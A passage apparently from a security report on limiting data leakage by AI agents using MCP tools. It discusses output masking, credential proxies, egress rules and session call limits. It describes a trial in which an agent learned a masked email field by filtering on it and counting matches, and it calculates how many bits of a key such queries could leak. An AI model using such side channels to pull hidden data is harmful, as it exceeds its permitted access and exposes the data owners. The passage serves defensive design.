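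Removing whole fields from a response requires knowing where the fields are. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write and maintain that description. Neither masking nor a credential proxy helps when the agent must read a customer list to do its job, so those sessions still need the egress rule or one of the finer-grained designs.

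A masked value may also leak through searches. In one OBPE trial, the agent couldn't see an email field but could filter records by it, and it learned about the contents from the number of matches. If a database let an agent search a hidden key this way, each yes-or-no query about a single record would reveal at most one bit. For the 119-bit key from the earlier calculation, a session limit of 25 calls would leave at least 94 bits unknown. A call limit is useful here because this kind of theft takes many steps, unlike reading a key and sending it.
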